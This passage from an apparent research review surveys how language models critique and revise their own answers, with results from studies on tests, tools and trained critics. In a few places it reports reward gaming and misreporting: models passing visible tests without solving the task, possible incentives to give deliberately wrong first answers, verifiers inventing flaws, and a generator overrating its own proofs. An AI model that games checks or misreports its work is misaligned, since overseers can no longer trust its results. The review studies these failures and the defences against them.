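A model that revises an answer also gets another chance to solve the problem, as the earlier tests of direct refinement showed. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) sampled eight solutions to each maths problem, put each solution through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction, and then took a vote among the results. On a standard set of 500 maths problems, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% with this method, compared with 29.4% for a plain vote over eight solutions. Three larger models gained 2.6 to 6.6 points.

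Both methods start with eight solutions per problem, but refinement uses far more computation. Each refined solution takes 13 model outputs, one for the first attempt and three for each of four rounds, so refinement takes 104 outputs per problem, compared with eight for the plain vote. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods did not have equal computing budgets.

Without the written critiques, the same procedure still raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score to 55.6%, so most of its 28.6-point gain came from rewriting and only 2.4 points came from the critiques. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained for maths, critiques added 1.2 points, or about six problems. The smaller model may have improved so much because many of its first answers failed for simple reasons, such as being incomplete, but the study doesn't establish this.

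Other results also suggest that models often repair errors by solving the problem again. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model detected only 10.1% of its errors when asked to find them, but corrected 29.1% when asked to revise. When it was given its own judgement of where the error was, it corrected only 12.8%. A bad critique can evidently be worse than none, because it points the model to the wrong step.

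The same study found that the most accurate of its three models, a DeepSeek model that was right 94% of the time, corrected the smallest share of its errors, 16.7%. At those rates, revision would lower the model's score if it made more than about 1.1% of its right answers wrong. A strong model's few remaining errors may be the ones it is least able to detect.

### Models that reason before they answer

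Many newer models work through a problem at length before giving a first answer. They may notice mistakes as they do so, which leaves fewer for a separate round of critique to find. Tie and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the small gains they saw with DeepSeek-V3.

Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, found that revision could worsen the answers of models that reason at length before answering. They tested one round of Self-Refine on number puzzles, word sorting, chess and competition maths. Average accuracy fell from 73% to 70% for OpenAI's o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length first, rose from 34% to 36% on average, but its accuracy on word sorting fell from 86.3% to 78.8%. It corrected more than half of its wrong lists but introduced errors into about 17% of the right ones.

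Some of the losses seem implausibly large. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 84.7% to 52.0% on the Game of 24, even though solutions to the game are very easy to check. On the same puzzles, o3-mini fell from 86.7% to zero with a method that uses a checklist of yes-or-no questions. That drop looks more like a problem with the format of the answers than the model changing its mind about every puzzle it had solved.

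Wan and colleagues had more success when they asked the model to restate the task, listing the quantities, the constraints and the type of problem, and then answer again without critiquing its first answer. This raised the average to 78% for o3-mini and 72% for DeepSeek-R1. Part of the gain may come from instructions that would also have improved the first prompt. Still, the result suggests that when a model has misunderstood a problem, going back to the question can help more than examining the answer.

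### Where self-critique helps

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on tasks chosen to differ in how easy they are to check. The tasks included satisfiability (SAT), the same kind of logic puzzle as the 3-SAT task in the 2022 summary study, and BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of hard reasoning questions. The table shows accuracy before and after revision on SAT and on the multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard.

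| Model | SAT puzzles | Multiple-choice reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 27.8% → 26.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 42.0% → 47.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 35.0% → 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 39.0% → 42.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 84.0% → 85.1% |

Every model improved on SAT, where the revision prompt included an instruction to check the clauses one by one. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed none of its right SAT answers to wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, it corrected 12.8% of all its answers but changed 13.3% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly.

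Gemini 3 Pro improved even from a high starting point, because it rarely changed a right answer. On the reasoning questions without answer options, it corrected only about 9% of its wrong answers but spoiled only about 0.5% of its right ones, and its accuracy rose from 80.9% to 82.3%. GPT-4 had lost 6.5 points on school maths in 2023 because it changed right answers much more often. But models do not preserve right answers this well on every type of question. On expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of all its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong.

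The researchers also had two other models rate 23 kinds of reasoning task by how easy they are to check and how much reasoning they need. Tasks rated higher on either measure tended to gain more from revision. Revision raised accuracy by 16.2 points on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, 12.7 on arithmetic with times and dates, and 10.1 on counting objects. It lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on film recommendations, 3.4 on recognising sarcasm and 2.5 on questions about sport. On those tasks the model has no rule to check an answer against, so revision mostly gives it a chance to change the answer.

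Stav and colleagues used no labels to guide revision, and they checked that the later prompts contained no new facts about the task. But on the reasoning questions without answer options, they told the model in the first prompt to act as a "precise short-answer engine", then invited it to reason in the later prompts. That could explain why tasks that need a lot of reasoning gained the most. The SAT result is less open to this objection, since they asked the model in the first prompt to analyse the formula and stated that every clause had to be true. They did not compare revision with voting on any task, so the study shows that unaided revision can improve an answer, but not that it is the best use of the extra computation.

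Tasks with no single right answer are harder to assess. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue on 98.7% of turns and scored worse, while the other four models scored better. The study did not cover long-form writing or summaries. Huang and colleagues had left open the possibility that revision might help with style and safety, because models may be better at recognising an inappropriate answer than a flawed argument. Even in those cases, it makes sense to try putting the same requirements in the original prompt first.

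The tasks that benefit most from self-critique have explicit rules, and for many of them a short program can check answers faster than the model and without mistakes, as with SAT solutions or Blocksworld plans. Self-critique would be more valuable for problems that have rules but no ready-made checker, such as planning a holiday or scheduling meetings from a description in ordinary English. Results on such problems are weaker so far. In tests by Bohnet and colleagues, self-critique raised accuracy on block puzzles from 39.2% to 65.0% when the puzzles were stated in a formal planning language, but only from 20.3% to 29.7% when they were stated in ordinary English.

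## Revision guided by tests, tools and other outside evidence

A test can remove most of the risk that revision will spoil a correct answer, because the model can leave a program alone if it passes and try again if it fails. If the test never fails a correct program, revision can only increase the number of correct programs. Answer labels give the same protection and users don't normally have them, but they can often write a test without knowing the solution.

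Outside evidence can also show where the error is. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models the error messages from their failed Python programs and asked for corrections. On one standard set of problems, the models repaired about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name, which the message identifies, but only about 45% of those in which the program ran and gave a wrong result.

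### One repair loop

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, divide self-repair into four stages: writing a program, running the tests, explaining the failure and repairing the program. Suppose a coding agent writes the faulty version of `n_lists`, which repeats a single list n times, and the user has supplied this test:

```python
lists = n_lists(3)
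lists[0].append(5)
assert lists == [[5], [], []]
```

1. The agent runs the test, which fails. The output shows that the test expected `[[5], [], []]` and got `[[5], [5], [5]]`.
2. The agent writes a critique: "`[empty] * n` repeats one list, so a change to the first entry changes them all."
3. It replaces the line with `[list() for _ in range(n)]`.
4. It runs the test again. The test passes, and the agent stops.

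The agent had a reason to revise when the test failed and to stop when it passed. The critique added the cause of the symptom shown in the test output. But the agent might also have fixed the bug by rewriting the function without a critique. Whoever wrote the test had also already done much of the critic's work by thinking to change one list and check the others.

### What the test adds and what the critique adds

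In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) added these kinds of help one at a time. In one task, models translated 560 functions from C++ to Python, with ten tests for each. The table shows the percentage of functions they translated correctly.

| What the model had to work with | Codex | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, no revision | 80.4 | 89.1 | 77.3 |
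| Notice that the code was wrong | 89.3 | 91.6 | 80.9 |
| Test results | 91.6 | 92.7 | 88.8 |
| Test results and its own explanation of the code | 92.5 | 92.7 | 90.4 |
| Its own explanation, with no tests run | 83.9 | 89.1 | 78.0 |

GPT-4 gained 13.1 points in total. Of these, 3.6 came from knowing which programs had failed and trying again, 7.9 from seeing the test results, and 1.6 from the written explanation. Without the tests, the explanation added less than a point. GPT-3.5 gained nothing from explanations, with or without the tests.

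In these explanations, the model described what its code did, line by line, as programmers sometimes do aloud to find a bug, so they weren't quite critiques. In preliminary trials, also asking the model to describe the error didn't help further.

Running code can provide useful evidence even without a test. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user wants the names of customers who have both an order marked "On Road" and an order marked "Shipped". The first database query finds customers with either. The second searches for a single order with both markings and returns an empty table, from which the model infers that no order can have two statuses. The third finds the customers who appear in both groups. On a full set of such tasks, explanations raised Codex's accuracy from 81.3% to 84.1%, but GPT-4's only from 73.2% to 73.6%.

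In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had a model check its answer with other tools, write a critique based on the results, and revise. They also ran each experiment without the tools, so the model had to supply the evidence itself.

For factual questions, the tool was Google search. ChatGPT's average score, measured by word overlap with the reference answers, rose 7.7 points with search and 2.3 without it. An older model, text-davinci-003, gained 5.6 points with search and none without it. Kamoi and colleagues object to such comparisons in general, because a model that can search while revising could also have searched before answering. Gou's team did test a method that searches while answering, and ChatGPT scored 8.2 points lower with it than with CRITIC.

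For school maths, the model wrote a short program and a Python interpreter ran it. Revision raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 72.5% to 78.2% with the interpreter and to 77.0% without it, so most of the gain did not depend on the tool. This is plausible because the interpreter can show that a program crashes or prints 350, but not that the right answer is 150. For text-davinci-003, however, revision raised accuracy by 2.1 points with the interpreter and lowered it by 1.8 points without it.

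### Repair or a fresh start?

These experiments mostly compare a revised answer with a single first attempt. But a developer who has a test for correct programs could also sample many programs and keep one that passes. Olausson and colleagues therefore compared repair with fresh sampling, using the same total number of programs for each. If a model wrote n programs and made m repairs of each, they compared the result with n + nm independent attempts.

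On difficult programming problems, GPT-4's success rate with ten first drafts and one repair of each was 1.05 times its rate with 20 fresh attempts. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, its success rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh attempts. Varied first drafts mattered more than many repairs, probably because a varied set was more likely to include a draft close to a solution. GPT-3.5 gained little or nothing from repair on the same problems.

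*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested three small Qwen coding models using the idea behind a placebo, which separates a drug's effect from the effect of being treated. After failing a task, each model got up to eight more attempts, with one of four kinds of prompt. The table shows the percentage of 378 tasks solved.

| Prompt after a failure | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
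|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| The original task only | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| The failed code and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| The failed code and the test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with a request to diagnose the failure first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

With test output, the smallest model seems to do 12.2 points better than with no retry, but it does 6.1 points worse than when it is simply asked again. Models that were shown their failed code often copied it. Depending on the model and prompt, 33% to 68% of retries were almost identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% when the models started afresh. Asking for a diagnosis reduced the copying but used far more tokens, and the largest model's 0.8-point advantage over starting afresh was not statistically significant.

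Describing the failure to the model added little, but the tests were still useful. Even when the model saw only the original task, they determined whether it tried again or stopped.

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, found more value in the description. The study used even smaller models and 290 cases in which all eight earlier attempts had failed. Given four more attempts, models that saw their failed code and the facts of the failure solved 26 cases. The published differences imply that they solved 11 when generic advice replaced the facts, and 8 when they saw only the code. But models that started afresh also solved 26, so the facts seem only to have offset the harm of showing the failed code.

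Larger models may use test output better. Arimbur tested two methods on 164 problems: up to five attempts with repair, and five fresh samples. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, solved 93.3% with repair and 90.9% with fresh samples, a difference of four problems. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did better with fresh samples, solving 79.9% compared with 76.8% with repair. Repair also used about half as many tokens for the larger model. However, the fresh-sample runs appear to have produced all five programs even when the first one worked, which would account for much of the saving. The two methods also used different randomness settings.

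Asking the models to reason about the error before fixing it added 1.8 to 5.5 points to the gain from repair in the three models Arimbur compared. Some of that may be noise, because the 70-billion-parameter model's first-attempt score varied by three points between runs with the same first prompt. The first prompt also asked for code without explanation, so part of the benefit may have come from letting the model reason at all.

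The best evidence that a critique can matter comes from replacing the model's critiques with people's. Olausson and colleagues had 16 people explain the faults in 40 incorrect programs written by GPT-4. GPT-4 then wrote repairs based either on these explanations or on its own. The repairs passed the tests 52.6% of the time with human explanations and 33.3% of the time with GPT-4's own. On the hardest problems, the figures were 14.7% and 3.7%.

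GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for people. People also sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did. Only two of the human explanations contained more than a single line of code, so GPT-4 wasn't just copying a solution from them. Good critiques evidently helped a lot, even though the model's own critiques had added little in most of the other experiments.

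### When the model is told exactly what went wrong

Newer models still often fail to use accurate feedback. In *CCTU*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 200 tasks that required tools such as search functions. Each task had an average of seven types of rule. For example, a model might have to obtain authorisation before reading certain data. A program checked every step. If the model tried to read the data without authorisation, the program rejected the step and named the tool the model had to use first.

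Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.4% of its violations. Every other model corrected less than 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected only 18.6%. Some violations are hard to undo, so a failure to correct one doesn't always mean the model ignored advice. For instance, a model that has used up its allowed number of turns can't fix anything.

Following rules and recovering from mistakes were different skills. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.2 completed 18.2% of the tasks without breaking a rule, and Opus 4.6 completed 14.8%. When tasks with corrected violations also counted, Opus 4.6 reached 34.2% and GPT-5.2 reached 24.5%. Extended reasoning sometimes made corrections worse, because a model changed correct settings as well as the one the program had rejected. Checking the whole answer therefore doesn't stop a model from changing the parts it got right. These models date from early 2026 or before, and current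 ones may do better.

*To Run or Not to Run* (2026) reports that running code didn't consistently help agents repair larger programs either. It covers 3,000 attempts by three coding agents to fix 200 bugs, under five rules about running code.

### How common outside evidence has become

Developers have nevertheless moved towards external feedback. In their July survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) report that almost every new system they collected bases its critiques on an outside signal, such as a test, a search result or a formal solver, and that papers on intrinsic self-correction have become rare.

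Chen, Wang and Qu give no count for either statement. They collected 871 papers by searching a preprint site, then added 379 on topics those searches had covered poorly, including verifiers and other ways of evaluating answers. They sorted the papers mostly with keyword rules, and one person corrected the results. They call the collection a sample rather than a census, and it can't show what companies do without publishing. It is reasonable evidence of a trend in published research, but not of how large the trend is.

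They also conclude that models do not reliably improve their answers without an external signal. That is too strong, since models have improved their block-moving plans and answers to logic puzzles by checking them against stated rules. But it fits most of the evidence on tasks without such rules.

### Where tests and tools fall short

Olausson and colleagues assumed that a complete set of tests was available, which they acknowledge is unlikely in ordinary software development. For example, an agent can repair a booking system until it passes every test, but if no test covers two customers booking the same seat at once, the system can still sell that seat twice.

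An agent can write the missing tests itself, but it may make the same mistake in a test as in the program. For example, if both wrongly apply a discount before tax, the test will pass. Chen, Wang and Qu describe CoSPlay, a system meant to reduce this problem by revising a set of programs and a set of tests together, using each to find faults in the other.

Showing a model the test also lets it pass the test without solving the problem. The test for `n_lists` above uses only n = 3, so a function that always returns three separate empty lists would pass. Researchers can detect this with tests the model never sees. İşcan required programs to pass such hidden tests, while Verma scored programs on the same tests that supplied the feedback. Any advantage from reusing the tests would have gone to the prompts that showed test output, yet for the two smaller models those prompts still did no better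 than a fresh start.

The same problem affects one of CRITIC's most impressive results. Gou and colleagues used an automatic toxicity scorer to guide revisions of ChatGPT's text, and the estimated chance of producing a toxic passage fell from 19.2% to 4.0%. When ChatGPT revised without the scorer, it rose to 22.3%. But the same scorer also measured the final result, so we can't tell whether the text became less offensive or the scorer merely failed to flag it.

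For much writing, no tool can check the quality that matters. A search engine can confirm the facts in an essay on banning cars, but it won't show that the essay leaves out disabled residents. Chen, Wang and Qu describe a study of literary translation in which nine models revised their drafts. The revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original.

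## Training models to critique and correct themselves

Users rarely have an answer key or a complete set of tests, but developers have them for many training problems and can use them to reward a model for fixing its mistakes. They hope the model will keep this skill when it has to work without an answer key or tests.

### Why imitating corrections fails

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Google DeepMind's Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve 500 problems from MATH, a standard set of maths problems. They then told the model that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any it found. Before any extra training, the model's accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% after this prompt. Other researchers had already seen similar losses when they prompted models to correct themselves.

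The obvious remedy is to collect good corrections and train the model to imitate them. The researchers did this in two ways. They sampled many pairs of attempts and kept those in which the second attempt fixed a wrong first one. They also built artificial pairs by matching wrong answers with right answers to the same problem, much as Welleck and colleagues had done for their separate corrector. They then repeated both experiments with extra examples in which both answers were right. The last row of the table shows SCoRe, the reinforcement learning method they proposed. All figures are percentages of the 500 problems.

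| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Real corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Real corrections and unchanged right answers | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Artificial pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Artificial pairs and unchanged right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

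A model trained only on real corrections changed even more right answers to wrong ones than it had before training. Adding right answers to the artificial pairs made the model trained on them stop correcting anything, which Kumar and colleagues call "behaviour collapse".

A second problem was that the training examples contained the old model's mistakes, while the new model made different ones. As training on the artificial pairs went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its own.

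Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because the model trains on its current mistakes. But rewarding it for a correct second answer didn't prevent the collapse. A model can earn that reward by fixing a wrong answer, or by getting the answer right the first time and repeating it. Both strategies work equally well on the training problems, and the model learned to repeat its first answer.

### Rewarding the improvement between attempts

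SCoRe makes repetition less attractive in two stages:

1. The model earns a reward only for a right second answer, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can't do better by improving the first answer, so it has to learn to change it.
2. The model earns a reward for both answers, plus a bonus for improvement. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total is r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁), leaving out the penalty for drifting from the original model.

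The researchers recommend setting α above 1. If α is 2, for example, two right answers earn 2 points, a correction earns 3, two wrong answers earn nothing, and changing a right answer to a wrong one loses 1 point. Because a correction earns more than being right twice, the bonus could in principle teach the model to give a wrong first answer so that it can correct it. The maths results show no sign of this, since first attempts were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus.

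The study's headline result was a gain of 15.6 points on MATH. This figure is the change in the gap between the two attempts, not a rise in accuracy. The second attempt went from being 11.2 points less accurate than the first to being 4.4 points more accurate, so most of the gain came from no longer making answers worse. The model achieved the 4.4-point improvement by fixing 29 of the 500 answers and spoiling seven. Those 29 were still only about one in seven of the answers it had first got wrong.

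A developer would care more about SCoRe's final accuracy of 64.4%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers reached 61.8% on the first attempt, so SCoRe was 2.6 points better but needed a second attempt. Some evidence suggests that the second attempt was a good use of computation. Sampling 32 solutions per problem and taking a majority vote raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16, correcting each one and then voting raised it by 10.5.

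The other headline figure, 9.1 points for Gemini 1.0 Pro on the HumanEval set of Python problems, is also a change in the difference in accuracy between attempts. Final accuracy rose by 7.9 points, from 56.7% to 64.6%.

SCoRe trains a model to correct its answers but not to critique them. In one published example, the model needs the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. On the first attempt, it multiplies the numbers to get 192 and gives the remainder as 1. On the second, it replaces the 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7, which gives a product of 24 and the correct answer of 3. It never mentions that it had divided 192 wrongly, so a person reading the second attempt would not learn what was wrong with the first.

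*ReCrit* (2026) applies a similar idea to comments from outside. The model answers a science question, receives opposing, supportive or neutral feedback, and answers again. Giving up a right answer under criticism is rewarded differently from being wrong both times, although the final answer is wrong in either case. The distinction matters because a model that has learned to revise whenever someone objects will also accept false critiques.

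### A separate critic, rewarded for better revisions

Researchers can also keep the generator fixed and train another model to criticise its answers. The difficulty is deciding which critiques to reward. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CTRL, a method that gives each critique to a generator and bases the reward on tests of the program the generator writes next.

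Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, was both the generator and the starting point for the critic. Each critique had to discuss the program's strengths and weaknesses, suggest improvements and end with a verdict. Training had two stages.

In the first, the model wrote critiques after seeing what happened when a program ran. The researchers then trained it to write the same critiques without seeing the results. This imitation made its verdicts more accurate but, as in the SCoRe study, wasn't enough to improve revision. After one round of revision, the generator solved 8.36% of problems from a hard set called CodeContests, the same as with critiques from the untrained model.

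In the second stage, the critic wrote several critiques of the same program, the generator revised the program once for each critique, and the tests gave each revision a 1 or a 0. The training signal for a critique was

(its revision's result − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation.

If one critique in a group of four leads to a working program, that critique scores about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, the group provides no training signal. This comparison within a group is part of GRPO, a widely used method.

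With the trained critic, one round of revision raised the share of solved problems from 7.88% to 11.76%. The untrained model reached the same share only when it could see the test results while writing its critique.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved after up to five rounds of critique and revision.

| Critic | Qwen revising, CodeContests | GPT-4o revising, CodeContests | GPT-4o revising, LiveCodeBench |
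|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 7.9 | 20.6 | 32.3 |
| Untrained Qwen | 9.2 | 19.5 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 20.6 | 35.2 |
| Qwen trained with CTRL | 16.2 | 25.5 | 34.1 |

The middle column is the most interesting for oversight, because the trained critic helped GPT-4o, which was much better at these problems than the model the critic was trained from. GPT-4o's own critiques didn't help it at all. But on LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, the trained critic helped GPT-4o less than either untrained critic did. The main comparison is also between five rounds, which use up to eleven model outputs, and a single first answer.

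This reward doesn't require a critique to be true. If the critic invents a bug but also suggests a better algorithm, and the new program passes, the critique gets the full reward. Programs changed much more after a CTRL critique than after one from the untrained model, which gives some reason to suspect that this kind of help played a part. Xie and colleagues attribute the larger changes to the critic's willingness to recommend major revisions when a program needs them. Either way, a critic that works by proposing a different solution may be less useful to a person who wants to know what is wrong with the current one.

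*RefCritic* (2025) rewards the critic for a correct verdict as well as for better revisions. This rules out critiques that improve the revision but misjudge the original answer, though the critic's explanation still goes unchecked. Using a separate critic also means running two models. *Critique-RL* defends the extra computation by reporting that one answer revised with the trained critic's help beat a majority vote among 12 answers from a generator that was itself trained with reinforcement learning.

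### One model that solves and critiques

A single model that both solves problems and criticises answers is simpler to run than two separate models, and learning to criticise might also make it better at solving. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) found this improvement in *Critique Fine-Tuning*. They collected 50,000 answers from educational websites and had GPT-4o criticise them. In one sample, over half of the answers were wrong. They trained models with 7 billion parameters to imitate the critiques, then tested them on maths questions, which the models answered directly, with no critique.

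The best of the three models trained to write critiques averaged 57.1% across six sets of maths problems, compared with 50.4% for the same model trained to imitate GPT-4o's answers to the same questions. The other two beat their best answer-trained versions by 3.5 and 10.4 points. The critiques were longer than ordinary answers, but a version trained on shorter critiques still averaged 55.2%. The critique-trained models did better even though about 20% of a sample of 50 critiques contained mistakes. A model may learn more from a critique of a wrong answer than from a right answer because the critique shows both the mistake and how to avoid it.

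Training on critiques had made the model better at maths, but it still couldn't reliably judge its own answers. When the researchers had it criticise and revise them, it did consistently worse than when it answered directly, because it missed real errors and objected to correct work.

*Critic-CoT* (Zheng, Lou and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a larger model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. The model was trained on step-by-step critiques, keeping only those that approved a right answer or led to one. After training, its first answers to 500 maths problems were right 57.6% of the time, up from 50.4%. Revising those answers added only 0.2 points, or one problem. The model's critiques were more useful for discarding bad answers. When it sampled 512 answers per problem and discarded those it had faulted, a majority vote among the rest was right 68.4% of the time, compared with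 65.4% without the filter.

Studies differ on whether it helps to mix critique with ordinary training. Wang's team got worse results when they added 50,000 high-quality worked solutions to their critique data. *Critique-Coder* (2025) reports that mixing helped in reinforcement learning on programming problems. Training on both solving and critiquing scored 2.4 points higher than training on solving alone, but training on critiquing alone did worse than either. The results may differ because the GPT-4o critiques Wang's team used already contained much of what a worked solution would teach. A model rewarded only for judging programs, as in *Critique-Coder*'s critique-only training, gets little practice at writing them.

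Neither approach directly trains the model to use its critiques. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CURE*, train the whole cycle:

1. The model writes four solutions to a problem, and a program marks them.
2. For selected solutions, the model writes a verdict and a short hint about how to approach the problem.
3. The program deletes the old solution, and the model tries four more times with only the problem and the hint.
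4. If the model solves a problem only after a hint, the successful solutions become training examples for solving the problem without one.

The old solution is removed because a pilot test suggested that models tend to repeat their wrong answers when they can see them. Verma later found the same tendency in small coding models.

The verdict and the hint need different training signals. The program supplies the correct verdict, and the model learns to imitate it. The reward for a hint is the success rate after the hint minus the success rate before it, with a small penalty for bad formatting. For example, if one of the four original solutions was right and two of the four new ones are, the reward is +0.25 before any penalty.

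At test time, the model has no answer key. It tries again only when it judges its own answer incorrect, up to eight attempts in all. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of maths problems for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | First answer | After up to eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on right answers only | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| CURE | 42.0% | 44.9% |

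Training on verdicts seems to have mattered most. Without it, extra attempts barely helped. A version without training on hints improved for three or four rounds but stalled earlier than the full method.

The hints can be very general. In the published example, the model puts a point on the wrong side of a line while finding the area of a triangle. Its hint is to "double-check the geometric relationships and segment placements", which would suit almost any geometry problem and doesn't identify the error. After three more attempts, the model is still wrong. It writes another hint of the same kind, then gets the right answer, 54. The model may simply have needed a fifth try, in which case the verdicts helped mainly by keeping it trying.

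A comparison with voting supports this reading. On 500 MATH problems, the CURE model reached 82.8% when it revised its answer over up to eight attempts and 82.6% with a majority vote among eight independent answers, a difference of one problem. But revision took much less computation because it could stop as soon as the model approved an answer. It used about 1,800 tokens per problem, compared with about 6,400 for eight answers from the ordinary model.

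*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) has the model critique every step as it reasons. Training rewards the model when its last verdict matches whether the final answer is right. It doesn't directly check the critiques of earlier steps, so the model can explain an error badly and still earn the reward.

### A verifier that supplies the reward

All of these methods need a right answer or a set of tests, and a mathematical proof has neither. A program can compare a solution's final number with an answer key, but checking a proof means reading its reasoning. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier model to read and score proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the verifier's scores then served as the reward for a proof generator.

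The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any flaws and gives a score s′. A complete and rigorous proof should get 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs in the same way, and the verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the mathematician's score.

A verifier rewarded only for its score receives full reward if the score is right, even if it lists flaws that don't exist. Tests that count only verdicts have the same problem. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade whether the listed flaws were real and justified the score, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a right score supported by invented flaws received no reward.

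The average grade for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier assigned those grades, and the verifier had been trained to raise them, so some of the gain may not reflect better critiques.

The team next used the verifier to train the generator. They noticed that when they asked the generator to write a proof and assess it, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The model could use criticism from outside but wasn't critical enough of itself. Their solution was to pay for honesty. The generator writes a proof and a self-critique with a score, and earns

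0.76 × (the verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (the grade for its self-critique).

Anything in the wrong format earns nothing. The table works through some cases, assuming that an honest self-critique gets full marks.

| Proof | What the generator reports | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (1) | Correct | 1.00 |
| Correct (1) | Fundamentally flawed | 0.76 |
| Small errors (0.5) | Small errors | 0.62 |
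| Small errors (0.5) | Correct | At most 0.50 |
| Fundamentally flawed (0) | Fundamentally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fundamentally flawed (0) | Correct | 0 |

The model receives some reward for admitting that its proof is flawed and none for denying it, but a correct proof earns far more. Its best strategy is therefore to find and fix the flaws before submitting the proof.

As the generator improved, its remaining errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new examples. Labelling them by hand would have been slow, so the team had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check every reported flaw. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, that score became the label. If it confirmed no flaws, the proof counted as correct. The team discarded the unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this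 procedure replaced human labelling completely. It relies on the idea that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, which is also the main argument for giving critiques to people. The team reports that the labels matched expert judgement well but gives no figure.

The final model wrote and checked proofs. For the hardest problems, it started by writing 64 proofs and checking each one 64 times, then rewrote the best proofs using checks that had found flaws. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, up to a limit of 16 rounds. Human experts then graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with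 its proof.

This is the strongest evidence in the section that training can produce useful self-critique without an answer key at test time. The experiments don't include a generator trained without the honesty reward, so we can't tell how much that reward contributed. The method also depends on experts who can grade the first proofs and critiques. One model ended up both writing and checking the proofs, so its checks may miss the same kinds of errors that its proofs contain.

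### Learning from a weaker critic

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li et al., 2026) argues that a supervisor less capable than the model should criticise the model's answers instead of labelling them. Even if a weak critic doesn't know the right answer, it can point out a missing condition, which the stronger model may know how to address.

They first tested this without training. Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, answered questions. A version about a quarter of its size criticised the answers, and Phi-4 then revised them. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following exact instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on hard science questions.

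The comparison was with Phi-4's first answers, not with direct refinement, so some of the gain may have come simply from revising. Another of the researchers' experiments suggests that much of it did. They gave Phi-4 sixteen tries at each instruction and counted a success if any try worked. Phi-4 succeeded on 77.8% of the instructions without critiques and 90.8% with them. When the researchers reused a critique that had made a right answer wrong, wherever they could find one, Phi-4 still succeeded on 88.0%. On the science questions, however, these bad critiques removed the whole benefit.

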